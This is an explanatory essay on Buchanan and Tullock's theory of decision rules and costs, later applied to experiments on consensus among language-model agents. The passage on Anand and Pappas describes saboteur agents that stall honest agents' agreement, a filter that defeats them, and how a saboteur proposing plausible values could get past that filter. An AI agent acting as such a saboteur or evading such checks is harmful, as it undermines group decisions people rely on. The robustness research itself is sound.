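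In a large country, the organisers of such a bill need about a quarter of the voters to win the House and about a quarter to win the Senate. If the Senate's districts cut evenly across those of the House, and the two sets of supporters overlap only by chance, one sixteenth of all voters will belong to both. The organisers then need

¼ + ¼ − 1/16 = 7/16

of the voters. They could try to win both chambers with the same quarter, but then every supporter would count twice. Replacing one of them would take two new people, so each could demand about twice the usual reward, and the organisers would save nothing.

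A single chamber could give the same protection by requiring seven eighths of its members to agree. But that would make every bill harder to pass, including those on matters like criminal law, where neither side may care more than the other. With two chambers, a bill that most voters want will usually have a majority in both, so the second chamber mainly makes it harder to pass bargains for minorities with strong interests. This is the best argument for a second chamber, although such bargains could still pass with the support of seven sixteenths of voters, which is less than half. Buchanan and Tullock calculate that they would need the support of three quarters if each chamber represented all voters, and not just the winning side in each district.

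A second chamber elected from the same districts as the first gives no such protection, though it may examine bills more carefully. Real legislatures fall somewhere in between. Each American state elects two senators and contains whole House districts, so some coalitions can still win both chambers with very few voters. Buchanan and Tullock say that farmers had an advantage in Congress because the districts of both chambers already grouped them together. Members of the two chambers can also trade votes, which may help a minority pass its bill. The president's veto makes this harder, because a president who answers to the whole electorate has reason to reject a bargain that most voters oppose.

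## Checking what the members want and whether they stand as equals

Only part of the argument in *The Calculus of Consent* requires members to be selfish, and much of the rest depends on how they stand in relation to one another. The book can look like a theory about selfish people because of examples like the township, where each farmer votes for other people's roads to get more from the tax fund than he pays in.

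### What Buchanan and Tullock assume about motives

In the book's third chapter, *Politics and the Economic Nexus*, Buchanan and Tullock distinguish two versions of their model. In the broad version, members may want anything, for themselves or for others, as long as they do not all want the same things. This assumption is enough to derive the two cost curves. A woman who gives all her money to the poor still bears an external cost if the town taxes her to build a racecourse, and a decision-making cost if she has to spend evenings arguing against it. In the narrow version, people on average choose more wealth over less when they vote. Buchanan and Tullock need this version to predict what groups will do, such as that a township will spend too much on roads.

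Buchanan and Tullock compare their approach with the economist Philip Wicksteed's account of markets. Wicksteed used the example of the apostle Paul, who repaired tents for a living. Paul may have worked for love of God, his church, his friends or himself. The theory of markets applies in every case, as long as he disregards his customers' interests when he deals with them.

Even in the narrow version, Buchanan and Tullock claim only that some political behaviour is self-interested, and that people have the same character when they vote as when they shop. In the book's twentieth chapter, *The Politics of the Good Society*, they remark that a man who spends his free time watching television is unlikely to vote for higher taxes to pay for concerts and libraries. They also name events that would count against their theory, such as American watchmakers asking the president to lower the tariff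 on Swiss watches.

Buchanan and Tullock also start from self-interest out of caution. The economist Dennis Robertson had called love a scarce resource, and they want rules that require as little of it as possible. When members restrain themselves, as some participants in the Heidelberg vote-trading experiment may have done, external costs are lower and a group can manage with weaker rules.

A little algebra shows how far concern for others reduces conflict. Suppose two people divide 100, and each values a pound for the other at *w* times a pound for herself. If she receives *x*, her satisfaction is

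*x* + *w*(100 − *x*) = 100*w* + (1 − *w*)*x*.

Each extra pound is therefore worth 1 − *w* to her. If *w* is 0.5, she has half as much reason to haggle as a selfish person, and if *w* is 1, she has none. If *w* is above 1, the two start to quarrel again, because each insists that the other take the money. *The Politics of the Good Society* contains a similar warning that people who follow the golden rule literally can clash as sharply as selfish ones. Buchanan and Tullock want people to love their neighbours but also to leave them alone when they want to be left alone.

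Kindness can also go wrong because one person has to guess what is good for another. *The Myth of Benevolence*, a chapter from a later book by Brennan and Buchanan, points out that if A cares about B's well-being, A acts on A's own estimate of it, not B's. A group of altruists may therefore force things on a member for her own good, and she will count them as external costs.

### When one person could decide for everyone

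Buchanan and Tullock make a serious argument when they tease about the benevolent dictator. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they write that if the common good is fairly easy to determine and everyone pursues it, giving all effective power to a single decision-maker, with a hierarchy of officials, may be perfectly rational. The case is even stronger if something keeps that person benevolent, and people may think that regular elections are enough. Buchanan and Tullock suspect that this reasoning explains much of the support for modern administrative government.

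If both conditions hold, nobody expects to lose from another member's decision, so C(*k*) is zero under every rule. That leaves D(*k*), which is lowest when *k* is 1. If the boat owners let any one of them spend the common fund, their only worry would then be that two might order the same engine.

Neither condition is enough on its own. Sincere people who find the common good hard to determine have reason to consult several members. Members who look after themselves have reason to fear whoever decides, even if the common good is obvious. Even a single decision-maker has to put effort into making up his mind. Buchanan and Tullock leave this effort out of D(*k*), but they mention that the economist Frank Knight liked to ask when a person should stop weighing the pros and cons. People often save themselves the trouble by forming habits, which Buchanan and Tullock compare to a constitution for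 one person.

Few groups meet both conditions, but a group of similar people may come close. Similarity lowers both external costs and decision costs, so the best rule may require more votes or fewer. In the club of nine with *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.25, the best rule was seven votes. If the members become more alike, and this halves the harm, *a*, and cuts the trouble of the talks, *b*, by four fifths, the best rule requires eight votes. If it instead cuts *a* by three quarters and *b* by only a fifth, the best rule requires five. The members gain either way, since their total cost falls from 16.25 to 3.70 in the first case and to 9 in the second.

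### What people need in order to agree on rules

The club's members can agree on a rule because none of them knows which side she will be on in later votes. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* lists the conditions that would have to hold before a member pressed for a rule that favoured her instead. She would have to foresee the issues and how the generally best rule would settle some of them, dislike those results, and know of another rule that would suit her better. Her gains on those issues would have to outweigh any losses under the other rule elsewhere, and everyone else would have to accept that rule.

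People can often foresee a few issues and think of a rule that would help them. Knowing whether the rule will still help them after many other decisions is much harder, and the other members will not agree to a rule designed to exploit them. Members may still honestly disagree about how a rule would work, such as how long talks would last under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock expect them to settle such disagreements by discussion.

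Members must also approach the choice as equals. They can differ in wealth and talent, but they must accept their differences without resentment, and no difference may provide a predictable basis for a permanent coalition.

To see why, suppose five members of a club of nine belong to one family and always vote together. The club will make ten decisions, each of which costs 10 to every member outside the winning coalition. D(*k*) is 0.8*k*². Under a rule of five, the family decides alone and each of the four outsiders loses 100. Under a rule of seven, the family needs two outsiders each time. If it picks them at random, each outsider is left out half the time and loses 50 on average. The table shows each person's total expected cost, rounded to whole numbers.

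| Votes required | Family member | Outsider | Someone who does not know which she will be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **20** | 120 | 64 |
| 6 | 29 | 104 | 62 |
| 7 | 39 | 89 | **61** |
| 8 | 51 | 76 | 62 |
| 9 | 65 | **65** | 65 |

Someone who does not know her position would choose a rule of seven votes. Once people know their positions, the family wants five and the outsiders want nine. The outsiders could try to pay the family to accept a higher number. Moving from five votes to seven costs the family about 96 in extra talks and saves the outsiders about 123, so both sides could gain from a deal. But the outsiders would be paying for protection that people unsure of their positions would have given one another for free. The price would also be higher if the family profits from its decisions.

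Buchanan and Tullock accept this limit. They write that a dominant group in power would never choose on economic grounds to give others an equal part in government. They conclude that their analysis has little relevance to a society sharply divided by class, race, religion or ethnicity if one coalition has a clear advantage when people choose the rules. It can still apply to a diverse society in which people move between groups, because coalitions there are unlikely to last.

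A permanent coalition can also form in a group that starts out equal, and Buchanan and Tullock use this danger to explain why people might forbid the sale of votes. A perfect market for votes would lower external costs. In practice, though, members with strong interests might keep buying votes from those with weak ones until the same coalition won every time. A member could therefore reasonably support a ban on selling votes and still want legislators to trade them. Under unanimity she would have no reason to support the ban, because nobody could use a bought vote to harm a third person.

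### Unequal people without rules

Buchanan later decided that assuming equality made the theory too easy to refute. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he asked whether unequal people with no rules could still agree on some.

Buchanan built on a model by his colleague Winston Bush, imagining two people who share an island without law. Each can produce food, steal the other's or guard his own, and each puts more effort into theft and defence until the food he would gain or keep is no longer worth the extra effort. Bush called the outcome the natural distribution. Neither person has a right to anything, but each knows roughly what he will end up with. Effort spent on theft and defence produces no food, so both can gain by agreeing to do less of it.

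Suppose the weaker islander would harvest 10 baskets in peace and the stronger 12. In anarchy they lose 4 baskets between them to the fighting and end up with 5 and 13. The stronger will not agree that each should keep his own harvest, because he would then get only 12. But both would accept a treaty that gave them 7 and 15. If one person is much stronger, Buchanan adds, the treaty may amount to slavery, in which the weak work for the strong and keep a little more than they need to survive. Unequal people can therefore make agreements that benefit them all, but the terms reflect what each could have taken by force. Anyone who objects to the slave's contract needs a standard of fairness other than mutual benefit.

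The islanders also have to keep their agreement. According to Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, several economists around Buchanan treated this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two neighbours earn 3 each per season if both are honest and 1 each if both steal. If only one steals, he gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

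Tullock concluded in "The Edge of the Jungle" (1972) that long-term contracts and many other useful trades would not survive without an enforcer. He expected that the people best at using force would overpower the rest and impose a government, which could still benefit everyone by stopping other violence. Thomas Hogarty, another member of the circle, argued against anarchy with three cases: brown rats, the boys in the novel *Lord of the Flies* and an American Civil War prison camp. These cases are weak evidence of how free adults would behave.

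Cooperation becomes easier if the neighbours expect to meet again. Suppose each is honest until the other steals, and steals every season after that. Let *δ* be the chance that another season follows. Staying honest is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) to each neighbour, while stealing is worth 5 now and 1 in every later season, so honesty pays if

3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is at least ½. As Powell and Stringham recount, Michael Taylor's *Anarchy and Cooperation* (1976) used repeated games of this kind to argue that people can sometimes cooperate without a state. It is harder in a large group, where a thief may find a new victim each season.

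Buchanan was once more hopeful. Dughera and Marciano (2024), in *Buchanan and the social contract*, find a theory of spontaneous cooperation in his earlier work. They argue that he held it until the 1970s, when worsening conditions in America convinced him that people needed a social contract and political institutions to enforce it. Even his later criticism of spontaneous order applied only to large groups, according to another paper by Marciano and Dughera. In *The Limits of Liberty*, he still described the ideal society as anarchy, where nobody coerces anybody else.

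Anthony de Jasay challenged the remedy in *The State* (1985). He argued that if people are too selfish to keep agreements without an enforcer, the people who run the state will be selfish too, and it is unclear how a constitution could bind those who enforce it. Buchanan called this analysis "flint-hard" in a review and recognised it as a serious challenge to his own theory. A younger group of economists developed the objection in Stringham's *Anarchy, State and Public Choice* (2005). Christopher Coyne argued that if repeated dealings are too weak to protect property under anarchy, as Tullock thought, they may also be too weak to restrain a ruler.

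This is a serious problem for any theory of constitutions, because a member gains from a well-chosen rule only if those with power obey it. Constitutions can still work, because a ruler who needs soldiers and taxpayers to keep cooperating may be better off obeying the rules, much as the neighbours are better off being honest. A written constitution can help by showing everyone when the ruler has broken it, but it will not help people whose cooperation the ruler doesn't need.

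### If everyone wants the same thing

Knight often remarked, Buchanan and Tullock report, that nobody had analysed how to organise a society of angels. Suppose that all members want exactly the same outcome and never cheat. They then have no reason to hold out or exploit one another, but four problems remain:

- They may hold different beliefs about how to reach the outcome.
- One member may know something that another needs to know.
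- They may have to choose between options that are equally good.
- They may make mistakes in carrying out what they decided.

The French mathematician Condorcet studied the problem of different beliefs in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options, one of which is right. Each member picks the right one with the same probability *p*, above one half, and the members err independently. In a group with an odd number of members, a majority is then right more often than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With *p* at 0.7, one person is right 70 per cent of the time, and the majority is right 78 per cent of the time in a group of three, 84 per cent in a group of five and 90 per cent in a group of nine. If *p* is below one half, larger groups are right less often.

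But each further opinion adds less than the last and takes time. If five people all repeat what one surveyor told them, their majority is right only as often as the surveyor is.

The theorem can also help a group choose how many votes to require. Suppose the five boat owners care only about keeping the boat sound, and each is right 70 per cent of the time about whether the hull needs a repair.

| Votes required | Chance of approving a needed repair | Chance of approving an unnecessary one |
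|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 2 | 97% | 47% |
| 3 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

Suppose also that the hull is as likely to need the repair as not. If three owners say yes and two say no, the odds are 7 to 3 that the repair is needed. The owners should go ahead with three votes unless an unnecessary repair is more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as bad as a missed one. If four say yes and one says no, the odds rise to (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. So a group whose members share one aim may still want to require more than a simple majority if acting wrongly is much worse than failing to act.

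But a vote can waste what members know. Suppose all five must agree, and Anna thinks the hull is sound. Her vote matters only if the other four vote yes. If those four voted according to their own views, the odds are 12.7 to 1 in favour of the repair, even counting her own view, so she should vote yes too. But if all five reason this way, they will approve every repair, whatever they saw when they inspected the hull. They would do better to share what they saw before voting.

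Comparing notes takes time. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner worked out when it is worthwhile in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They define a team as a group whose members share one payoff but may have different information and control different actions. Member *i* observes *y*ᵢ and follows a rule *a*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ), which specifies what to do in response. The team chooses these rules to maximise the expected value of

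*u*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ, *x*),

where *x* is the true state of the world. It also chooses who should tell whom what, and subtracts the cost of doing so.

Suppose Anna can find out whether a mechanic is free, and Ben can find out whether a crane is free. The mechanic and the crane are each free half the time, independently of each other. A repair is worth 100 and needs both, and each booking costs 30 with no refund. If Anna books the mechanic whenever he is free and Ben does the same with the crane, they gain 40 a quarter of the time and lose 30 half the time, an average loss of 5. If they can't talk to each other, their best plan is to book nothing.

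Now suppose Ben tells Anna whether the crane is free. If he books whenever the crane is free, and she books only when the mechanic is free too, they gain 2.50 on average. If she also replies before he books, they gain 10, so the reply is worth up to 7.50 of their time. A vote would not replace these messages, because both already want the repair and need to know whether it is possible this week.

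Even complete information may not be enough. Suppose Anna and Ben want to sail together and can meet at either of two piers, but cannot phone each other. The table gives Anna's payoff first, then Ben's.

| | Ben goes to the east pier | Ben goes to the west pier |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to the east pier | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Anna goes to the west pier | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

If two people choose between two piers at random, they miss each other half the time, and five people would all reach the same pier only one time in sixteen. The argument for delegation works well here because nobody minds which pier another member chooses. If they have no way to appoint someone, they may all think of the same obvious place, such as the pier with the café. Economists call this a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling. Buchanan suggests in *Constitutional Contract* that, for a similar reason, two islanders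 might settle on the simple rule that nobody steals, if it leaves both better off than anarchy.

Finally, members may agree on the right plan and still carry it out badly. If a job has five steps and a member gets each right 95 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds 77 per cent of the time. If a second member checks each step and corrects four mistakes out of five, the job succeeds 95 per cent of the time. A group with one person in charge would still need such checks.

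### When sincere people have different aims

These remedies do not settle a disagreement between unselfish people who want different things. Suppose the boat owners decide to give their boat to charity. Three want to give it to a sailing school for poor children, and two want to sell it and give the money to a hospice. None of them stands to gain, and they may agree on all the facts about both charities. Buchanan and Tullock point out that each person has her own idea of the public interest.

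Bargaining then returns, because the hospice's supporters can exaggerate how strongly they feel, trade their votes on another matter or, if they have a veto, hold out. They may even bargain harder than selfish people, because someone who would give up her own money may feel she has no right to give up a patient's bed. Bargaining also returns with a small change to the example of the piers. Suppose the east pier is worth 10 to Anna and 6 to Ben, and the west pier is worth 6 to Anna and 10 to Ben. Both still want to meet, but each now has a reason to insist on the pier they prefer.

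Members can share their evidence to try to find out which kind of disagreement they have. If the owners agree once they have all read the same survey of the hull, they differed only in what they believed. If they still disagree, they may interpret the survey differently or have different aims. It can be hard to tell which, because someone who expects to lose an argument about aims has a reason to present it as an argument about facts.

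Moral aims can also create external costs, even when nobody loses money. Buchanan and Tullock discuss a man who thinks prostitution is wrong. He may leave the people involved alone if he believes they harm only themselves, but if the practice makes his own life worse, he bears an external cost and may want the group to forbid it. He has to weigh that cost against the risk that the state, once it can legislate on morals, will forbid something he does. Buchanan and Tullock also ask what he would pay to end the practice, and suspect that many moral standards would weaken if people had to pay for them. But what he would pay depends on his wealth as well as his convictions, and the test does not suit every moral aim. Someone who opposes slavery because it violates the slaves' rights need not accept that what she would pay to end it affects whether the group should forbid it.

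## Measuring agreement among AI agents with a shared aim

Experiments with language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, show that the decision cost, or the cost of reaching agreement, can be high even among AI agents that all have the same goal. This is surprising if most of that cost comes from bargaining, as Buchanan and Tullock argue, because agents with the same goal have nothing to bargain over.

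### Settling on a number that nobody cares about

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, designed a game in which agents had to agree on a number and none gained from one number rather than another. Each of 4, 8 or 16 agents started with a random number between 0 and 50. In every round, each agent proposed a number, gave a short reason and saw what all the others had proposed. The agents then voted on whether to stop, and the game ended once two thirds of them voted to. They had 50 rounds to agree, and they succeeded if they all held the same number when the game ended and one of them had started with it.

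The agents succeeded in only 41.6 per cent of 600 games, none of which included a saboteur. The success rate fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. Most failed groups ran out of time rather than settling on a wrong number, so their loss was a decision cost. This cost grew with group size, as Buchanan and Tullock expected, even though no agent was holding out.

The choice of model mattered more than the size of the group. Berdoz and colleagues used two small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which anyone can download. Groups succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time with the larger model and 15.8 per cent with the smaller one. Agents using the larger model succeeded in 75.4 per cent of games when their instructions did not mention saboteurs, but in 59.1 per cent when the instructions warned that there might be some. The warning also doubled the time they took to agree.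 When Berdoz and colleagues added a real saboteur to a group of eight honest agents, the success rate fell sharply, again mostly because the talks stalled.

All the agents see the same list of proposals, so they could finish in one round if each took the lowest number on the first list, but nobody had given them such a rule. One agent may move to the middle of the list while another adopts its neighbour's number, and they can fail to agree round after round.

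### A procedure that discards extreme values

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave the agents part of a method. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, which used an even smaller model, and a varying number of saboteurs, which tried to pull the others towards 0 or 50. A simple program sorted the proposals and removed a fixed number from each end before the honest agents saw them. For example, if the proposals are 2, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22 and 49 and the program removes two from each end, the agents see only 20, 20 and 21.

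With two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed in 10 per cent of games without the filter and in all games with it. With four saboteurs, the filter raised the rate from 30 to 100 per cent. Without the filter, groups with six saboteurs failed every game, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. The filter also helped groups with no saboteurs, raising their success rate from 60 to 100 per cent. Each figure comes from only ten games, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the differences are large.

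A classic theorem in computer science is that a group can guarantee agreement against any saboteurs only if more than two thirds of its members are honest. With 15 honest agents, that allows up to seven saboteurs. The agents without a filter often failed with just two. The theorem establishes only that a reliable method exists, not that agents will find it for themselves.

Once the filter is in place and all the honest agents see the same few middle numbers, their next proposals will probably lie close together whichever number each agent picks, and the range soon shrinks to a single number. The honest agents wanted to agree, and the saboteurs wanted to stop them, both with and without the filter. D(*k*) therefore depends on the procedure a group follows as well as on how many members must agree and how hard they bargain.

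This procedure works because it does not matter which number the agents agree on. If they were estimating the load a bridge can bear, filtering out extreme values could remove the estimate of the only agent that had read the plans. The saboteurs were also easy to defeat because they always proposed extreme values and did not know about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could get past it by proposing plausible numbers.

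### Choosing alike without talking

Copies of the same model can often agree on a choice without exchanging messages about it. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated a team of robots on a grid, where each robot had to reach a different goal. The team's aim was for its last robot to arrive as early as possible. If two robots chose the same goal, each queried its own copy of a language model about which of them should have it.

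Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. If robot 1 takes G, the team finishes after 8 steps, because robot 2 has to walk to H. If robot 2 takes G, the team finishes after 5 steps. Both copies should therefore name robot 2 for G, even though robot 1 is closer to it.

With five of the seven small models, the copies named the same robot at the first attempt in more than 90 per cent of conflicts, and the best model reached 99 per cent. The two weakest models reached 71 and 61 per cent. Copies that disagreed tried once more, and if they disagreed again, a random draw decided. A fixed rule favouring the lowest-numbered robot would settle every conflict at once, but it would give G to robot 1. With each of the seven models, teams finished sooner on average when the copies chose than when they followed this rule.

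These agents probably did better than those in the number game because one answer was usually better than the other and they all saw the same distances. They were also identical. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found that in free discussions among six agents, groups of Claude or GPT agents converged on a common view, while groups of DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen agents resisted converging.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, mixed different models, including some much stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5. In their game, a randomly chosen agent passed one of three meaningless labels to another, which remembered the last 20 labels it had heard. Nobody told the agents to agree, but populations tended to settle on a single label. The researchers then made up a group from equal numbers of agents running a strong, a medium and a weak model from the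 same family, and gave each model its own label. In all seven families they tested, the strongest model's label won most often. Agents may therefore have very unequal influence even when they have an equal say. This is harmless when the labels are meaningless, but a group might adopt a strong model's mistake in the same way.

Larger groups took longer to settle. The total number of exchanges grew roughly as *N*^1.3 to *N*^1.4, so the number per agent grew only as *N*^0.3 to *N*^0.4, about doubling from 3 agents to 24. Buchanan and Tullock expected a member's decision cost to rise faster and faster as more people had to agree, but they were describing people who bargain. These agents also had an easier task than those in the number game, since they had only three options and did not have to notice that they had agreed.

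### Voting and consensus on questions with right answers

On most tasks a group also needs to get the answer right. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared seven decision rules on six sets of questions while keeping everything else the same. Three copies of a small model, Llama 3 8B, discussed every question, each playing a different expert. Under the three consensus rules, they worked on one shared answer until a majority, two thirds or all of them accepted it. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then chose among several answers, for example by ranking them or dividing 25 points among them. The table shows the average scores out of 100, with a single agent that reasons step by step for comparison.

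| Task | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder general knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning in several steps | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The averages for voting exclude approval voting, in which agents could vote for as many answers as they liked. Agents often voted for every answer, and 59 per cent of the discussions that used approval voting ended without a decision.

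Consensus did slightly better on knowledge questions, and voting did much better on two of the three reasoning tasks. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that consensus makes the agents check a statement repeatedly, which catches factual mistakes, while voting lets them explore several lines of reasoning. In the murder mysteries, three agents seeking consensus did no better than one agent alone.

The number of agents that had to agree made little difference to the scores. In a group of three, a majority means two agents and unanimity means three, but scores under the two rules never differed by more than 2.3 points on any task. Scores from repeated runs of the same rule often varied by about as much. Having each agent draft its own answer before seeing the others' mattered more, improving performance by up to 3.3 per cent.

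Consensus took 1.42 rounds on average and voting took 3.38, but the agents had to talk for three rounds before they could vote, so the difference does not show that voting is inherently slower. The agents seeking consensus may also have agreed too readily.

In *L-MAD*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison using four models and yes-or-no questions about Japanese law. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

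| Model | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 85.2 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 80.9 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9 | 68.5 | 64.5 |

Consensus beat voting with the two larger models but lost to it with the two smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models correct one another's arguments, while smaller ones accept bad arguments when they have to agree. Four models and 264 questions are too few to establish a rule about size. A single agent did slightly better than either kind of group with the largest model, and clearly better with Llama.

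Both studies found that adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion tended to lower it. Nguyen and colleagues describe agents that reinforced each other's mistakes as discussion continued. Long discussions take time and can also make the decision worse. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) likewise found that some small models reach confident agreement on false claims.

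### When the jurors make the same mistakes

Condorcet's jury theorem holds only if the members of a group make mistakes independently. Copies of one model can choose the same robot because they judge a case the same way, and so they also tend to make the same mistakes.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, worked out what this does to a vote. They treat agent *i*'s judgement of a case as the sum of a shared part, *W*, and a part of its own, *ε*ᵢ:

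*Z*ᵢ = √*ρ* *W* + √(1 − *ρ*) *ε*ᵢ.

The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how much of their judgement the agents share. As more agents vote, their own parts cancel out, but the shared part remains. If each agent is right with probability *p*, the error rate of a very large majority approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* at 0.7 and *ρ* at 0.6, this comes to about 25 per cent. However many agents vote, the majority is then right only about 75 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent agents would reach 90 per cent.

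A *ρ* of 0.6 is realistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to accept or reject items such as factual claims, computer programs and solutions to mathematical problems. For pairs of open models from different families, *ρ* averaged about 0.6. For repeated answers from the same model, the median *ρ* was 1.00, so asking a model three times and taking the majority answer hardly helped.

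Shared errors also make a demanding rule less protective. Suppose each of five agents wrongly approves a faulty program a quarter of the time. A unanimity rule lets through about one faulty program in a thousand if the agents err independently, but one in four if they always err together.

Li and Hai still reduced the expected loss by 15.7 per cent compared with simple majority by setting the number of votes needed for approval according to how harmful a wrong approval was relative to a wrong rejection. More than four fifths of the improvement came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, and the rest came from allowing for shared errors. As with the repair to the boat's hull, the best rule required more votes when a wrong approval was more harmful.

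Using models from different companies does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *r*, their votes carry about as much information as

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli measured an *r* of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong 51 times, where independent judges would have done so less than once. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 per cent. On two other sets, the best judge beat the majority.

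These figures may exaggerate the problem, because Kohli counted an answer as right if it was the most common one among 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared mistakes may have been reasonable readings. But questions with definite answers give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model alone. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

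### One coordinator or a team of equals

Buchanan and Tullock expected decision costs to be lowest when one person decides. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of practical tasks. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides up the work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task as equals until they agree. The third kind mixes these two structures, and in the fourth, the agents work separately and their results are simply put together. The researchers used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some weaker models from the same companies, and gave the single agent as much computing as a whole team.

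The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 35 per cent of the time, a decentralised team 61 per cent and a centralised team 63 per cent. The work was easy to divide because one agent could read regulatory filings while another searched the news. In planning how to craft objects in the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, a single agent succeeded 57 per cent of the time, a decentralised team 33 per cent and a centralised team 28 per cent. One centralised team assigned one agent to look up a recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole job in three steps.

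Kim and colleagues put coordination overhead, relative to a single agent, at 285 per cent for centralised teams, which have a coordinator, and 263 per cent for decentralised ones. A coordinator that delegates has to give instructions and read reports, which leaves less computing for the task itself when the budget is fixed. A single decision-maker therefore saves the most computing when it can also do the work. Adding agents tended to make the results worse when one agent already succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time.

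*Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) examined the range between the two kinds of team by varying how much the other agents could decide for themselves. This had only a modest effect on how the teams worked, and the type of task had a stronger one.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

All these teams are far smaller than the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents proved that the equations can break down, 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. The agents ran on an unreleased model far stronger than those in the experiments on agreement.

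OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) partly explains how the company organised the agents. Staff divided them into groups whose members could communicate with each other, and gave the groups different versions of the problem. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others tried to prove that it can break down. A group of nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others.

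People therefore made several decisions that the agents would otherwise have had to agree on, such as which problem to pursue and when to share ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Keeping the groups apart at first also gave them a chance to develop different ideas, much as writing separate drafts did for the agents in Kaesberg and colleagues' study.

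The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. If the successful group sent all the messages, each of its agents sent about 270, or three an hour. The agents averaged about 48,000 tokens per message, which suggests that they spent most of their effort on mathematics rather than on talking to each other. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model.

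OpenAI does not explain how the 10,000 agents divided the work, whether some directed others, or whether they voted. It also does not compare them with a smaller team that had the same amount of computing, so we can't tell how much the size of the group contributed.

The agents did not need a vote to establish that the proof was correct. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. With such a check, a group can safely accept a proof from any one member, because a wrong proof will fail however many agents believe it. Shared mistakes then matter much less, because only one agent needs to avoid them. A similar check on the questions about Colombian law would have let the 15 models score 98.4 per cent instead of 84.3.

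## When AI agents serve people who disagree

A computer cannot settle who should pay for the boat's new engine the way it can check a proof. Suppose each of the five owners sends her own agent to negotiate the bill, with instructions to keep her share low. Even if the agents are copies of one model and have no interests of their own, they will haggle, because whatever one owner saves, the others have to pay. An agent can also hold out longer than a person, since it does not get tired or embarrassed.

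### The claim that bargaining will become cheap

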